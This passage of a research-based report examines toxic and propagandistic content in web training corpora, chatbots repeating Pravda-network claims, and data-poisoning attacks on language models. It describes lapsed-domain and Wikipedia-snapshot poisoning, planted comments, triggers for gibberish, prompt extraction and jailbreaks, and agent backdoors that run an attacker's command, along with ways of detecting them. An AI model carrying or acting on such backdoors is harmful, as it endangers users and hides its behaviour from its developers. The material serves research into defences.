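To check GPT-4o's labels, Mendu and colleagues compared them with two experts' hand labels for 491 web pages. For toxic pages overall, GPT-4o's precision was 0.87 and its recall was 0.79. Sexual content was the easiest category, with precision of 0.89 and recall of 0.87. For ideological harm, precision was 0.80 but recall was only 0.57, so GPT-4o missed 43% of the pages that the experts considered toxic in that category.

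Using these error rates to correct the web-wide figures does not work arithmetically. If no page counts under two categories, the test set contained 167 toxic pages and 324 that were not toxic.

- With a recall of 0.79, GPT-4o correctly flagged about 132 of the 167 toxic pages.
- With a precision of 0.87, those 132 were 87 per cent of everything it flagged, so it flagged about 152 pages.
- The other 20 or so were mistakes, which is about 6 per cent of the 324 harmless pages.

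Yet GPT-4o flagged only 4.1 per cent of Common Crawl altogether. If it had wrongly flagged 6 per cent of the harmless pages there, the total would have been at least 6 per cent. The standard formula for correcting such a count gives an impossible answer:

true share = (flagged share − false-flag rate) / (recall − false-flag rate) = (0.041 − 0.061) / (0.79 − 0.061) ≈ −0.03

The formula gives an impossible result, that minus 3 per cent of the corpus is toxic, because the test pages are much harder to classify than typical web pages. Mendu and colleagues started with a million random pages, used a broad prompt to keep about 50,000 with any connection to harm, and chose most of the test pages from those. About 211 of the 324 harmless test pages (65 per cent) were topical, compared with 3.4 per cent of the pages in Common Crawl. Many of the detector's mistakes were on news reports that quoted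 hateful statements without endorsing them. It presumably makes few such mistakes on pages unrelated to harm.

The same prompt also had different error rates on another test, a public collection of 1,680 short texts. Its precision was 0.72 and its recall was 0.91, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 16 per cent of the harmless texts. To correct the web-wide figures, experts would have to read random samples of flagged and unflagged pages from each corpus.

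Without such a check, even the ranking of the corpora is uncertain. If all 20 mistakes in the test set were on topical pages, GPT-4o would wrongly flag about one topical page in ten. Roughly one percentage point of FineWeb's 3.9% would then be false alarms, compared with less than half a point of Common Crawl's 4.1%.

The results also depend on which model labels the text. With the same prompt, Google's Gemini 2 Flash had a recall of 0.55 and its smaller Gemma 2 27B only 0.23, though the researchers had tuned the prompt for GPT-4o. They also trained a small detector, HarmFormer, on 253,000 of GPT-4o's labels. Its precision of 0.88 and recall of 0.81 measure agreement with GPT-4o, so HarmFormer could score well while repeating GPT-4o's mistakes.

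### Why falsehood is hard to detect

Sexual content usually has a distinctive vocabulary. Hateful text is harder to detect because a detector has to work out whether the writer endorses a statement or only reports it, but the text normally contains enough evidence to tell. A false statement may contain no sign that it is false. For example, "The trial enrolled 200 patients and found no side effects" reads the same whether or not the trial took place.

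A detector therefore has to compare the claim with facts from another source. A detector that relies on what a language model has learned is relying on text from the same web, and it has no information about events after the model's training. Some false claims also become true later, such as a report that an army has captured a town. Others contain only true sentences but mislead by leaving out relevant facts.

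The scores from Mendu and colleagues fit this explanation only loosely. Recall was 0.61 for hate and violence and 0.57 for ideological harm, but the test set had only 43 toxic pages in the first category and 50 in the second, so the difference could easily be chance. Still, closer analysis of a single page should help a model tell a quotation from an endorsement, but it will often not reveal that the page's facts are invented.

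### What models wrote when given the start of a harmful page

Mendu and colleagues also tested whether models produce harmful text. They took 10,376 passages from the labelled pages and cut each one where the continuation seemed most likely to be harmful. Six models, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families, then continued the passages. On average, GPT-4o labelled 26.7 per cent of the results as toxic.

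That average combines very different cases. When the opening was toxic, the result was toxic 76 per cent of the time. However, GPT-4o labelled the opening and the continuation together, so a text with a harmful opening could be labelled toxic almost regardless of what the model added. When the opening was safe or topical, the models made it toxic 12.3 per cent of the time. The rate was 7.3 per cent for hate and violence and 13.7 per cent for ideological harm.

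Some of these cases were mild. One opening was a complaint that only manufacturers had studied microwave ovens. A model generated a continuation about the manufacturers having no interest in examining the harm to food and health, and GPT-4o labelled it toxic.

The 12.3 per cent is the more informative figure, but it does not describe chatbots. All six models were base models from 2024 without post-training, and the largest had 27 billion parameters. A base model is trained to continue text in the same vein, so its training objective should produce a fair number of harmful continuations. The researchers left for future work a comparison of one model trained on filtered data with another trained on unfiltered data, which would link these outputs to the toxic pages.

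### Imitative falsehoods

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting its training text, whether that text states a fact or a popular myth. In *TruthfulQA* (2021), Lin, Hilton and Evans used the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that a model gives because they are likely in its training text. They wrote 817 questions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best model, a version of GPT-3, answered 58 per cent truthfully, compared with 94 per cent for people.

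Larger models were generally less truthful, even though they did better on most other tests. Lin, Hilton and Evans suggested that this was because larger models predict text more accurately, including text that repeats myths. While writing the test, they discarded many questions that GPT-3 answered correctly, so the 58 per cent score does not estimate its accuracy in ordinary use.

The result is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-3 had little of the post-training that current chatbots receive, and it could not search the web. The questions and their correct answers have also been online for years, so newer models may have learned them.

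More recent tests use false claims from the news. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NPR and NewsGuard chose 15 false stories that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread since December 2025, and wrote a neutral question and a leading one about each. In July 2026 they put the questions to six popular chatbots, all with access to the web. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled, all six rejected the premise.

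NPR counted an answer as a success only if it opened correctly, analysed the claim accurately and reached the right conclusion. The remaining quarter includes muddled answers as well as complete failures. Meta AI, for example, accepted a fake report about Ukrainian soldiers in France and didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. The first page of ordinary search results left false stories unchallenged more often than the chatbots did, and the short AI summaries above search results did worse than both. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context.

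NPR also cites research at Washington University in St. Louis, which found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's summaries. Most of the unsupported claims lacked a citation and only a small fraction were fabricated, so the figure is not an error rate.

### First claims about the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that copy and translate pro-Russian material. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a European language model, a French government agency exposed the network in February 2024, when it had more than 190 sites, and the network published over 3.6 million articles that year. The sites seem to have very few readers, and The Decoder put one site's audience at fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

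Researchers at the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, suggested that the articles might be meant for machines. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, they called this "LLM grooming", which means publishing propaganda so that language models will repeat it. They wrote of "potential intent", which is not evidence that any model has changed.

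NewsGuard published apparent evidence of an effect in March 2025. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that ten leading chatbots, when asked about 15 false stories from the Pravda network, repeated the false claims 33 per cent of the time. In Riddle's breakdown of the 450 answers, the chatbots debunked the claim in 48 per cent and declined to answer in 18 per cent, and 56 answers linked to Pravda sites.

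Other outlets, such as Meduza in *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), then described the result as a problem with training data, but Sadeghi and Blachez had written of "retrieved data". A chatbot with web search can fetch a page seconds before it answers, even if no model has trained on that page. A link to a Pravda article is good evidence of retrieval but little evidence either way about training. An answer that repeats the story without a link could come from retrieval or training.

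A company can stop its chatbot from retrieving a site by adding it to a blocklist, but this doesn't remove a claim the model has already learned in training.

### Data voids

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) proposed data voids as a simpler explanation for the links to Pravda. A data void is a topic that reliable sources hardly cover, so a search for it mostly finds unreliable ones. Researchers first used the term for search engines, but it applies equally to chatbots that answer from search results.

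In April 2025 the researchers put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. Five came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned well-known false claims that major news outlets had debunked, and five matched obscure stories found on Pravda sites. They ran every prompt on each chatbot four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland, for a total of 416 answers. Of these, 21 answers, or 5 per cent, supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers, or 8 per cent, linked to Pravda sites, and nearly all of those came from Copilot. Four of the 34 used the link to support a false claim.

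All 34 links appeared in answers to NewsGuard's prompts or the obscure ones, and none in answers about the three well-known claims. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced links across all types of prompt. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for choosing obscure questions and for counting some answers that warned the user about the claim.

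Their results are good evidence that data voids explain the links. They are much weaker evidence against grooming through training data, because a link shows only what a chatbot retrieved, not what its model learned. The 416 answers also come from only 13 prompts, three of them about well-known claims. And someone could deliberately manipulate chatbots by filling a data void. Alyukov and colleagues think the Pravda network is unlikely to be doing this, since its sites copy pro-Russian material whether or not Western media cover the subject. But the network could still benefit from data voids without targeting them.

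The Global Disinformation Index, which campaigns against disinformation, tested models with questions about claims that pro-Russian sites promoted and mainstream media hardly covered (*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, 2026). Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claim in 70 per cent of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71 per cent. These figures include answers that attributed the claim to Russia or warned that nobody had confirmed it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28 per cent of the answers that repeated it (about 20 per cent of all its answers), and Mistral in 48 per cent (about 34 per cent of all its answers).

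One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry, with the caveat that it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral's eight answers ranged from denying that there was any evidence to stating the capture as fact. The claim dated from July 2026, so the models probably found it through live search.

GDI also tried blocking 191 sites from Claude's searches. The block reduced the number of answers with those sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to one. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed: it was 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the claims also reached Claude through sites not on the list.

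A further test, by the British think tank Demos, used claims from a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one in six of 3,000 answers from five models supported or amplified the claims. Together, the tests give a wide range of rates:

| Test | What counted against the chatbot | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | Repeating the false claim | 33% |
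| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Supporting the false claim | 5% |
| Demos, reported July 2026 | Supporting or amplifying the claim | About 17% |
| NPR, July 2026 | Failing to debunk the story clearly | About 25% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Presenting a contested claim as true | About 20% and 34% |

The rates differ mostly because the questions and the definitions of failure differ, so the table cannot show whether chatbots have improved. It does suggest that chatbots do worst on obscure claims. A working paper by Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher interviewed by NPR, likewise found that AI tools were wrong more often when questionable sources were common and reliable ones scarce.

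### Pravda pages in the training data

Some Pravda articles have reached Common Crawl. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), searched Common Crawl for the network's main English-language site and found 37 pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. But a single crawl contains about 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in one crawl, they would be one page in 50,000.

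DFRLab could not test whether a model had learned from these Pravda articles. It needed a large, publicly available base model and chose Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose training data ends in December 2023, before most of the articles appeared. It instead tested whether the model had learned from older propaganda, by giving it the first sentence of an article and checking whether it produced the rest.

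The model completed one article almost word for word, a January 2023 story from the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year. The model could not reproduce articles from another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites. DFRLab also checked several archived pages from a pro-Chinese network called Glassbridge and found no article text, because the pages load it with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler does not run. But the network also circulates press releases that do not depend on JavaScript, and the model reproduced one, about a Chinese state broadcaster's documentary on the Iraq War, almost word for word.

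DFRLab's evidence does not establish its conclusion that the concentration of Pravda pages "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses". The RT article shows that a model can memorise propaganda, but a base model that continues an article from its first sentence would not necessarily assert the article's claim when asked about it. The Doppelgänger result shows that thousands of archived pages may leave no text that this method can recover. Finding out how few documents it takes to change a model requires experiments that plant false text on purpose.

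Brandizzi's *The Digital Poisoners* reported a much larger count of nearly 2 million Pravda-related documents in Common Crawl's 2024 data. This count needs even more caution because it probably includes a lot of ordinary journalism. *Pravda* is also the name of a Slovak daily newspaper, and *Ukrainska Pravda* is a Ukrainian news site. In the full count, which goes back to 2013, a third of the documents were in Slovak and another third in Ukrainian. Brandizzi classed only 2.68 per cent of the documents as hard propaganda.

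### State media and the language of the question

The best evidence that propaganda affects models through training concerns state media in general. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports six studies. In one, models gave more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less media freedom. Waight and colleagues describe this comparison as correlational, and languages differ in many ways besides press freedom. They also found that commercial models described China's leaders and institutions more favourably when asked the same questions in Chinese rather than English.

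A government can influence language models without targeting them. If it controls most of the news in a language, ordinary crawling will collect its point of view. Much of that text may be slanted without being false, which makes it even harder to filter. The audits date from 2023 and 2024, but a co-author, Messing, has since found that newer models complete phrases from state media at substantially higher rates than the models in the paper. These rates measure memorisation, and a model can complete a slogan without endorsing it.

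Smaller audits of Russian claims also found that the language of the question matters, though not always in the expected direction:

- Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, tested open models that developers had adapted for particular countries. When asked in Russian, the model adapted for Ukraine resisted Russian disinformation least, and the one adapted for Russia rejected it most strongly.
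- 24 Канал's *Заставляют врать о войне* describes an audit of six models with seven Russian narratives in three languages. DeepSeek-V3 supported the Russian narrative in 29 per cent of its answers in Russian and in none of those in English or Ukrainian. With seven questions per language, 29 per cent is two answers.

The second audit also found that Alice, a chatbot from the Russian company Yandex, wrote an accurate answer about the killings in Bucha and then replaced it with a refusal. The model had evidently learned the facts from its training data, and something else in the product suppressed them.

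### Filtering by source

Software cannot reliably recognise false claims, but developers can remove sources known for making them. The developers of TildeOpen, a model for 34 European languages, removed pages from the training data if they came from Pravda domains or Russian state media under EU sanctions. *TildeOpen LLM* states that, to the developers' knowledge, nobody had filtered training data for Russian state propaganda before.

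A list of addresses is quick to apply and does not require anyone to judge individual articles, but it misses the same claims on other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Wikipedia articles that cited the network, and ISD's *Link by link* (2025) found hundreds of other web pages that linked to it. Some of those pages may debunk the network's stories, so a developer has reason to keep them. According to NPR, Wack and other researchers found that fact-checks in the training data may greatly improve a model's answers about false claims.

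## Can an outsider plant malicious content in the training data?

Data poisoning can bias the answers every user gets, or plant a backdoor that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the input. Either attack works only if the planted text gets into the training data and its effect lasts through post-training. Researchers have mostly studied these two requirements separately.

### Lapsed domains

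By 2023, hundreds of papers had examined what an attacker could do by poisoning a dataset they had access to. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an attacker would get that access.

One way to plant malicious content is to exploit datasets that are lists of web addresses. Many image datasets take this form because distributing the pictures themselves would raise cost, privacy and copyright problems. Each user downloads the pictures separately, sometimes years after the list was compiled. If a website's domain name has expired by then, anyone can buy it and put a different picture at the same address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's builder and its later users see different content.

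At 2023 prices, an attacker could have spent 60 dollars a year on lapsed web domains and controlled at least 0.01 per cent of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets with hundreds of millions of images each. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release because its builders had taken nearly a year to collect it, and some of the domains hosting its images had already lapsed.

To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought a few lapsed domains from each and logged the requests, without serving any images. They identified more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on the result. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60 per cent of the time.

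Dataset maintainers can defend against this attack by publishing a cryptographic hash of each file, a fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. The download program then discards any file that does not match its hash. The maintainers of six of the datasets adopted this defence after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. It stops the attack completely, but it also rejects files with harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. Websites had resized or re-encoded many of the others.

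The 60-dollar figure does not apply to chatbots trained on text corpora such as FineWeb. These corpora contain the text itself, so buying a domain later cannot alter a published copy. Someone could still put new text on a lapsed domain and wait for the next crawl, but they would not know whether the page would get through the filters.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

Training datasets use periodic snapshots of Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism on the live site within minutes, but a malicious edit made just before a snapshot stays in that copy even after a volunteer removes it from the site. When Carlini and colleagues studied them, the snapshots ran on a public schedule and copied the articles in a predictable order.

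Without making any edits themselves, the researchers estimated that an attacker could have got malicious edits into 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia's articles. They based this on the timing of past snapshots and records of how long volunteers took to undo changes. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were more vulnerable than the English one, and the highest estimate was 25.3 per cent. Limits on editing and bans on offending accounts would probably keep a real attacker well below these figures.

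Carlini and colleagues suggested copying the articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back while trusted moderators correct it. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits that volunteers catch from 50 to 90 per cent.

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) used the 6.5 per cent estimate to calculate how much of a real training corpus an attacker could poison this way. Wikipedia made up 4.3 per cent of the training data for OLMo, an open model, so an attacker could have poisoned about 0.27 per cent of that data.

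Neither defence works for the web as a whole, because Common Crawl has no trusted original to compare a page with and no moderators to review changes. Carlini and colleagues mention trusting only material that appears on many sites, but a poisoner could counter this by using many sites.

### Comments on other people's websites

A poisoner who doesn't own a website can often write on someone else's. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment under a web page would end up in a training corpus. They multiplied three probabilities:

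P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

Researchers looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found them on 3.4 per cent. They then replaced the real comments in the stored copies with planted ones and ran the pages through the tools that produced Dolma 3, a recent open corpus. Text extraction kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments, and the filters for form, language and quality kept 5.5 per cent of the remaining pages. Together, these rates imply that a planted comment would survive on about 0.13 per cent of all the pages (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055).

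The same method ruled out advertisements as another route. They also let strangers put text on a page, but Common Crawl saves the page before the advertisements load, so their text never reaches the corpus.

Graf and colleagues note that 0.13 per cent of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067 per cent of documents. This comparison assumes that the poisoner comments on every page with a comment section. Their posting tests also used only websites they had set up themselves. A real site may have comments without accepting them from strangers, and many sites block automated posting or delete spam. However, a poisoner could choose pages with comments, and would then waste fewer attempts than by posting to pages at random.

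### Poison that lasts through post-training

Zhang and colleagues ran the first experiments that poisoned language models during pretraining and then tested them as finished chatbots. They trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1 per cent, or 100 million, were poisoned. They then trained each model on clean examples of helpful and safe answers, followed by pairs of better and worse answers.

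They tried four attacks, each on a separate set of models:

- In the denial-of-service attack, the trigger was supposed to make the model produce gibberish. It did so in up to 100 per cent of answers after post-training. Without the trigger, the poisoned models were indistinguishable from clean ones on this measure.
- In the context-extraction attack, the trigger made the model repeat the text it had received, which could reveal a company's private instructions. The models with more than a billion parameters revealed more than clean models did under a hand-written attack.
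- The belief-manipulation attack had no trigger. It taught the model to prefer one product to another, or to get a factual comparison wrong, whoever was asking. The poisoned models favoured the planted answer more often than clean models did, including on questions worded differently from those in the poison.
- In the jailbreaking attack, the trigger was supposed to make the model comply with harmful requests. Post-training removed this effect, and the poisoned models were not consistently less safe than clean ones.

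The jailbreaking result is less reassuring than it seems. The trigger still changed the models' behaviour, often turning their answers into nonsense. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models, trained on only about 5 per cent of the full OLMo dataset, weren't capable enough to learn a coherent harmful response. If they are right, a more capable model might learn one.

The researchers then reduced the amount of poisoned data in the denial-of-service attack. The attack still clearly worked when poisoned data made up 0.001 per cent of the training data, or one million tokens.

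In 2025 Alber and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that planting medical misinformation in the same share of training tokens, 0.001 per cent, was enough to make models more likely to repeat medical errors. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests.

### The 250-document result

All these results describe poison as a percentage of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage. If it does, an attacker needs more poison as corpora grow, and the largest models are the hardest to attack.

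Souly and colleagues trained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The main runs used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. Each model's data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. These documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger, as in Zhang and colleagues' denial-of-service attack.

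The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

They found the same pattern with a different behaviour, switching from English to German, in a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters. It also held when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

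Souly and colleagues did not post-train their pretrained models, and they say they had not demonstrated a complete attack. When they continued to train the language-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. Producing gibberish is also an unusually simple behaviour to teach, and they chose it partly because they could measure it without post-training.

### Backdoors in agents

An agent that runs commands on someone's computer can do more damage than a chatbot that produces gibberish. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether poisoned pretraining data could make an agent run a command that downloads and starts a program the attacker controls.

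They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, mixed with poisoned documents. They then used only clean data to train each model as a command-line agent, which carries out requests by typing commands. This post-training used example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

The researchers used two types of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read, such as a web page. The other was ordinary text that would appear in file locations on a particular organisation's computers. The victim's own request can contain this second type, so the attacker doesn't have to plant anything after the model is released.

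The table shows how often the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the malicious command after all post-training, when 0.1 per cent of the data was poisoned. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Trigger | At least one success in 32 attempts | Success in a single attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The researchers gave the agent about 1,000 test requests, each 32 times. The middle column counts a request as a success if the agent produced the command at least once. Hu and colleagues argue that this is the right measure because a deployed agent would encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The last column shows how often the attack succeeds on a single occasion.

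The two columns also show that the backdoor worked unevenly. If every attempt with the rare string had an independent 1.8 per cent chance of success, about 44 per cent of requests would have succeeded at least once in 32 attempts. Only 10.5 per cent did, so the successes were concentrated in a small group of requests. The rare-string result also varied widely between training runs, from 3.8 to 20.0 per cent.

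Larger models were more vulnerable. With the ordinary-text trigger, the attack's success rate within 32 attempts rose from 13.1 per cent in the smallest model to 51.9 per cent in the middle one and 92.7 per cent in the largest. Without a trigger, the finished agents almost never produced the command. They also did about as well as unpoisoned agents on tests of general ability, so a developer who ran only those tests would have had no reason to suspect poisoning.

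The form of the poisoned documents made a large difference. Some imitated conversations in which an agent obeys the trigger, while others stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose. With the ordinary-text trigger, the prose documents produced the 92.7 per cent result and the imitation conversations only 3.2 per cent. The more effective form is also harder to filter out, because a false statement in a technical document is more difficult to recognise than a planted conversation.

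### Does the number of documents matter, or their share?

The protection a corpus gets from its size depends on whether an attacker must poison a fixed share of it or a fixed number of documents. In Hu and colleagues' main experiment, 0.1 per cent of 100 billion tokens is 100 million tokens. The same share of the 15 trillion tokens in FineWeb's first release would be 15 billion. The poisoned documents in Hu and colleagues' lower-dose runs averaged about 200 tokens, so an attacker would need about 75 million such documents. If 250 documents are enough whatever the size of the corpus, making it larger gives no protection.

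Hu and colleagues also tested the rare-string trigger with much less poison. Their lowest dose in the 100-billion-token corpus was 0.0005 per cent, or 500,000 tokens in 2,500 documents. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total.

| Study | Smallest amount reported to work | Share of tokens | Effect | Tested after post-training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 million tokens | 0.001% | Gibberish after a trigger | Yes |
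| Souly and colleagues | 420,000 tokens in 250 documents | 0.00016% for the largest model | Gibberish after a trigger | No |
| Hu and colleagues | 500,000 tokens in 2,500 documents | 0.0005% | Malicious command on 1.4% of requests within 32 attempts | Yes |

The last two rows involve similar amounts of text, but Souly and colleagues' models reliably produced gibberish, while Hu and colleagues' agent produced the command in only 0.07 per cent of single attempts. Increasing the poison twentyfold, to 50,000 documents, did no better, with success on 0.8 per cent of requests within 32 attempts. These figures amount to about 14 and 8 successful requests out of 1,000, each from a single training run. The command never appeared on the same tasks without the trigger, so the backdoor seems to have survived, but the results are too noisy to give a threshold.

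Hu and colleagues' attack failed every time with only 250 documents, at every model size they tried and with both triggers. This shows that 250 documents are not always enough, but it does not directly contradict Souly and colleagues, because Hu and colleagues used shorter documents, and 250 of them contain only about 50,000 tokens.

Another comparison fits neither theory. Hu and colleagues put 50,000 poisoned documents into each of three training corpora, of 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens. The rare-string trigger succeeded on 0.6, 20.8 and 0.8 per cent of requests, in that order. The rates should have been similar if only the number of poisoned documents mattered, and highest for the smallest corpus if only their share did. Model size grew with corpus size, which complicates the comparison. Each result also comes from one run, so chance may explain much of the difference.

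For simple behaviours measured before post-training, the number of malicious documents seems to matter more than their share of the training data. Nobody has yet established how many documents an attacker needs to plant a more complicated behaviour that survives post-training, or whether that number stays constant as models grow.

This also affects the estimate for website comments. Graf and colleagues calculate that getting 250 poisoned pages into a corpus would take between 100,000 and a million attempts. But their planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, so 250 of them would contain only about 12,500 tokens. Matching Souly and colleagues' 420,000 tokens would take 8,400 such comments, or about 6.5 million attempts at an inclusion rate of 0.13 per cent. Longer comments would require fewer attempts but might be easier for moderators to notice.

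### How far the experiments apply to commercial models

The largest model in any of the pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters, and the largest agent had 4 billion. Hu and colleagues expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, because attack success rose with model size throughout their main experiment. But Zhang and colleagues found this trend only for context extraction, and saw no clear pattern for the other attacks.

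Graf and colleagues found the opposite after instruction tuning. They planted comments that favoured one company over a competitor, at 0.1 per cent of tokens, and measured how often each model preferred the planted answer. Before instruction tuning, the comments raised that rate by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest model (65 million parameters) and the largest (1.3 billion). After tuning, the increase was 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. The effect disappeared in the largest model when the comments contained no labels marking a question and an answer.

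The difference may arise because ordinary post-training examples contain many questions and comparisons, which could weaken a planted preference, but never contain a rare trigger. Clean training would then have little opportunity to correct what the model learned about the trigger. None of the studies tested this explanation. It also would not fully account for the ordinary-text trigger, although file locations at one organisation are presumably uncommon in post-training data too.

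A more basic objection is that most of these experiments assume the poison has already reached the training text. Zhang, Souly, Hu and their colleagues all added the poison directly to the data. A real poisoner would have to get documents past the crawler and filters, and could not easily check which ones had got through.

Some kinds of poison are easier to filter out than others. Zhang and colleagues say a filter for unpredictable text might catch the gibberish used in denial-of-service attacks, but they expect false claims and repeated prompts written in normal English to pass most filters. Graf and colleagues tested using a language model to rewrite web pages as synthetic training data. The rewriting removed the gibberish and the repeated instructions but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims. The denial-of-service attack, which has the strongest evidence of working with a small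 number of documents, is therefore also one of the easier attacks to filter out.

Filtering can't be the only defence. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues, who taught a model to respond to secret prompts that never appeared in its training data. Searching the data for those prompts would have found nothing.

### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

An auditor may have no access to a model's training data, because the developer keeps it private or an attacker has deleted the evidence. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether an auditor could still find a trigger. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The auditor could inspect a model's parameters and knew what kind of bad behaviour to look for, but had no clean version of the model for comparison.

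They first tried methods that use the model's gradients to search for text that produces the bad behaviour. These methods never found the planted trigger, only general-purpose ways to get around the model's refusals, which also exist in many models without backdoors.

A much simpler method worked better. The researchers tried about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, along with the planted trigger, and ranked them by how often they produced the behaviour. The trigger stood out wherever the backdoor was effective. But including the trigger among the candidates made the auditor's task much easier. A real trigger may be several tokens long, and an auditor could not try every possible sequence.

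Hughes and colleagues did find some indirect warning signs. Some backdoored models scored unusually on a test of truthfulness, and some became easy to manipulate in general, even without the trigger. These signs could justify a closer look at a model, but they may be fainter when the poison is in the pretraining data, because Hughes and colleagues created their backdoors by fine-tuning on data that was 1 to 10 per cent poison.

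Planted beliefs are even harder to detect because they have no separate trigger. An auditor would have to think to ask about the particular company or fact the poisoner chose. *BackFlush* (2026), which proposes its own method for removing backdoors, argues that existing detectors are mostly designed for short, explicit triggers and do not work well for misinformation.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers plant harmless backdoors themselves to make detection research more realistic. *Gaperon* (2025), the report on a family of English and French models, describes doing this during pretraining, with triggers that make the models switch from English to French or German. Other researchers can now test their detectors on models they know contain a backdoor.

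Because nobody can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues recommend limits outside the model, similar to those that help against prompt injection. These limits can block a malicious command even if nobody has found the trigger. They do much less against a chatbot that recommends the wrong medicine, because the answer itself is harmful.

### Has anyone poisoned a deployed model?

None of these studies documents a pretraining attack on a deployed model. Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for signs that someone had already exploited lapsed domains, looking for domains whose owner and images had both changed. In one dataset they found one such domain, and its new owner was a domain dealer who showed adverts in place of the images. In the other, LAION-400M, they checked a few thousand domains with altered images and found nothing malicious. The search covered only one method of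 attack and data up to August 2022.

People publish material that could poison training data. The Pravda network's articles, for example, have reached Common Crawl, but nobody has shown that training on them changed a deployed model. In 2026, campaigners also urged people to poison the data that AI companies collect. This is evidence of intent but doesn't show that the poisoning works, because the material still has to be crawled, pass filtering and keep its effect through post-training. A public campaign also gives developers examples of what to look for.

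The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no attack has succeeded. A good backdoor does nothing until someone uses its trigger, and an odd answer could have many other causes. To confirm an attack, investigators would need to find the planted documents in the training data and show that a model trained without them behaves differently. Outsiders can rarely do either, because most companies keep their training data private and retraining a large model costs too much.

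## Why can the training data not be checked by hand?

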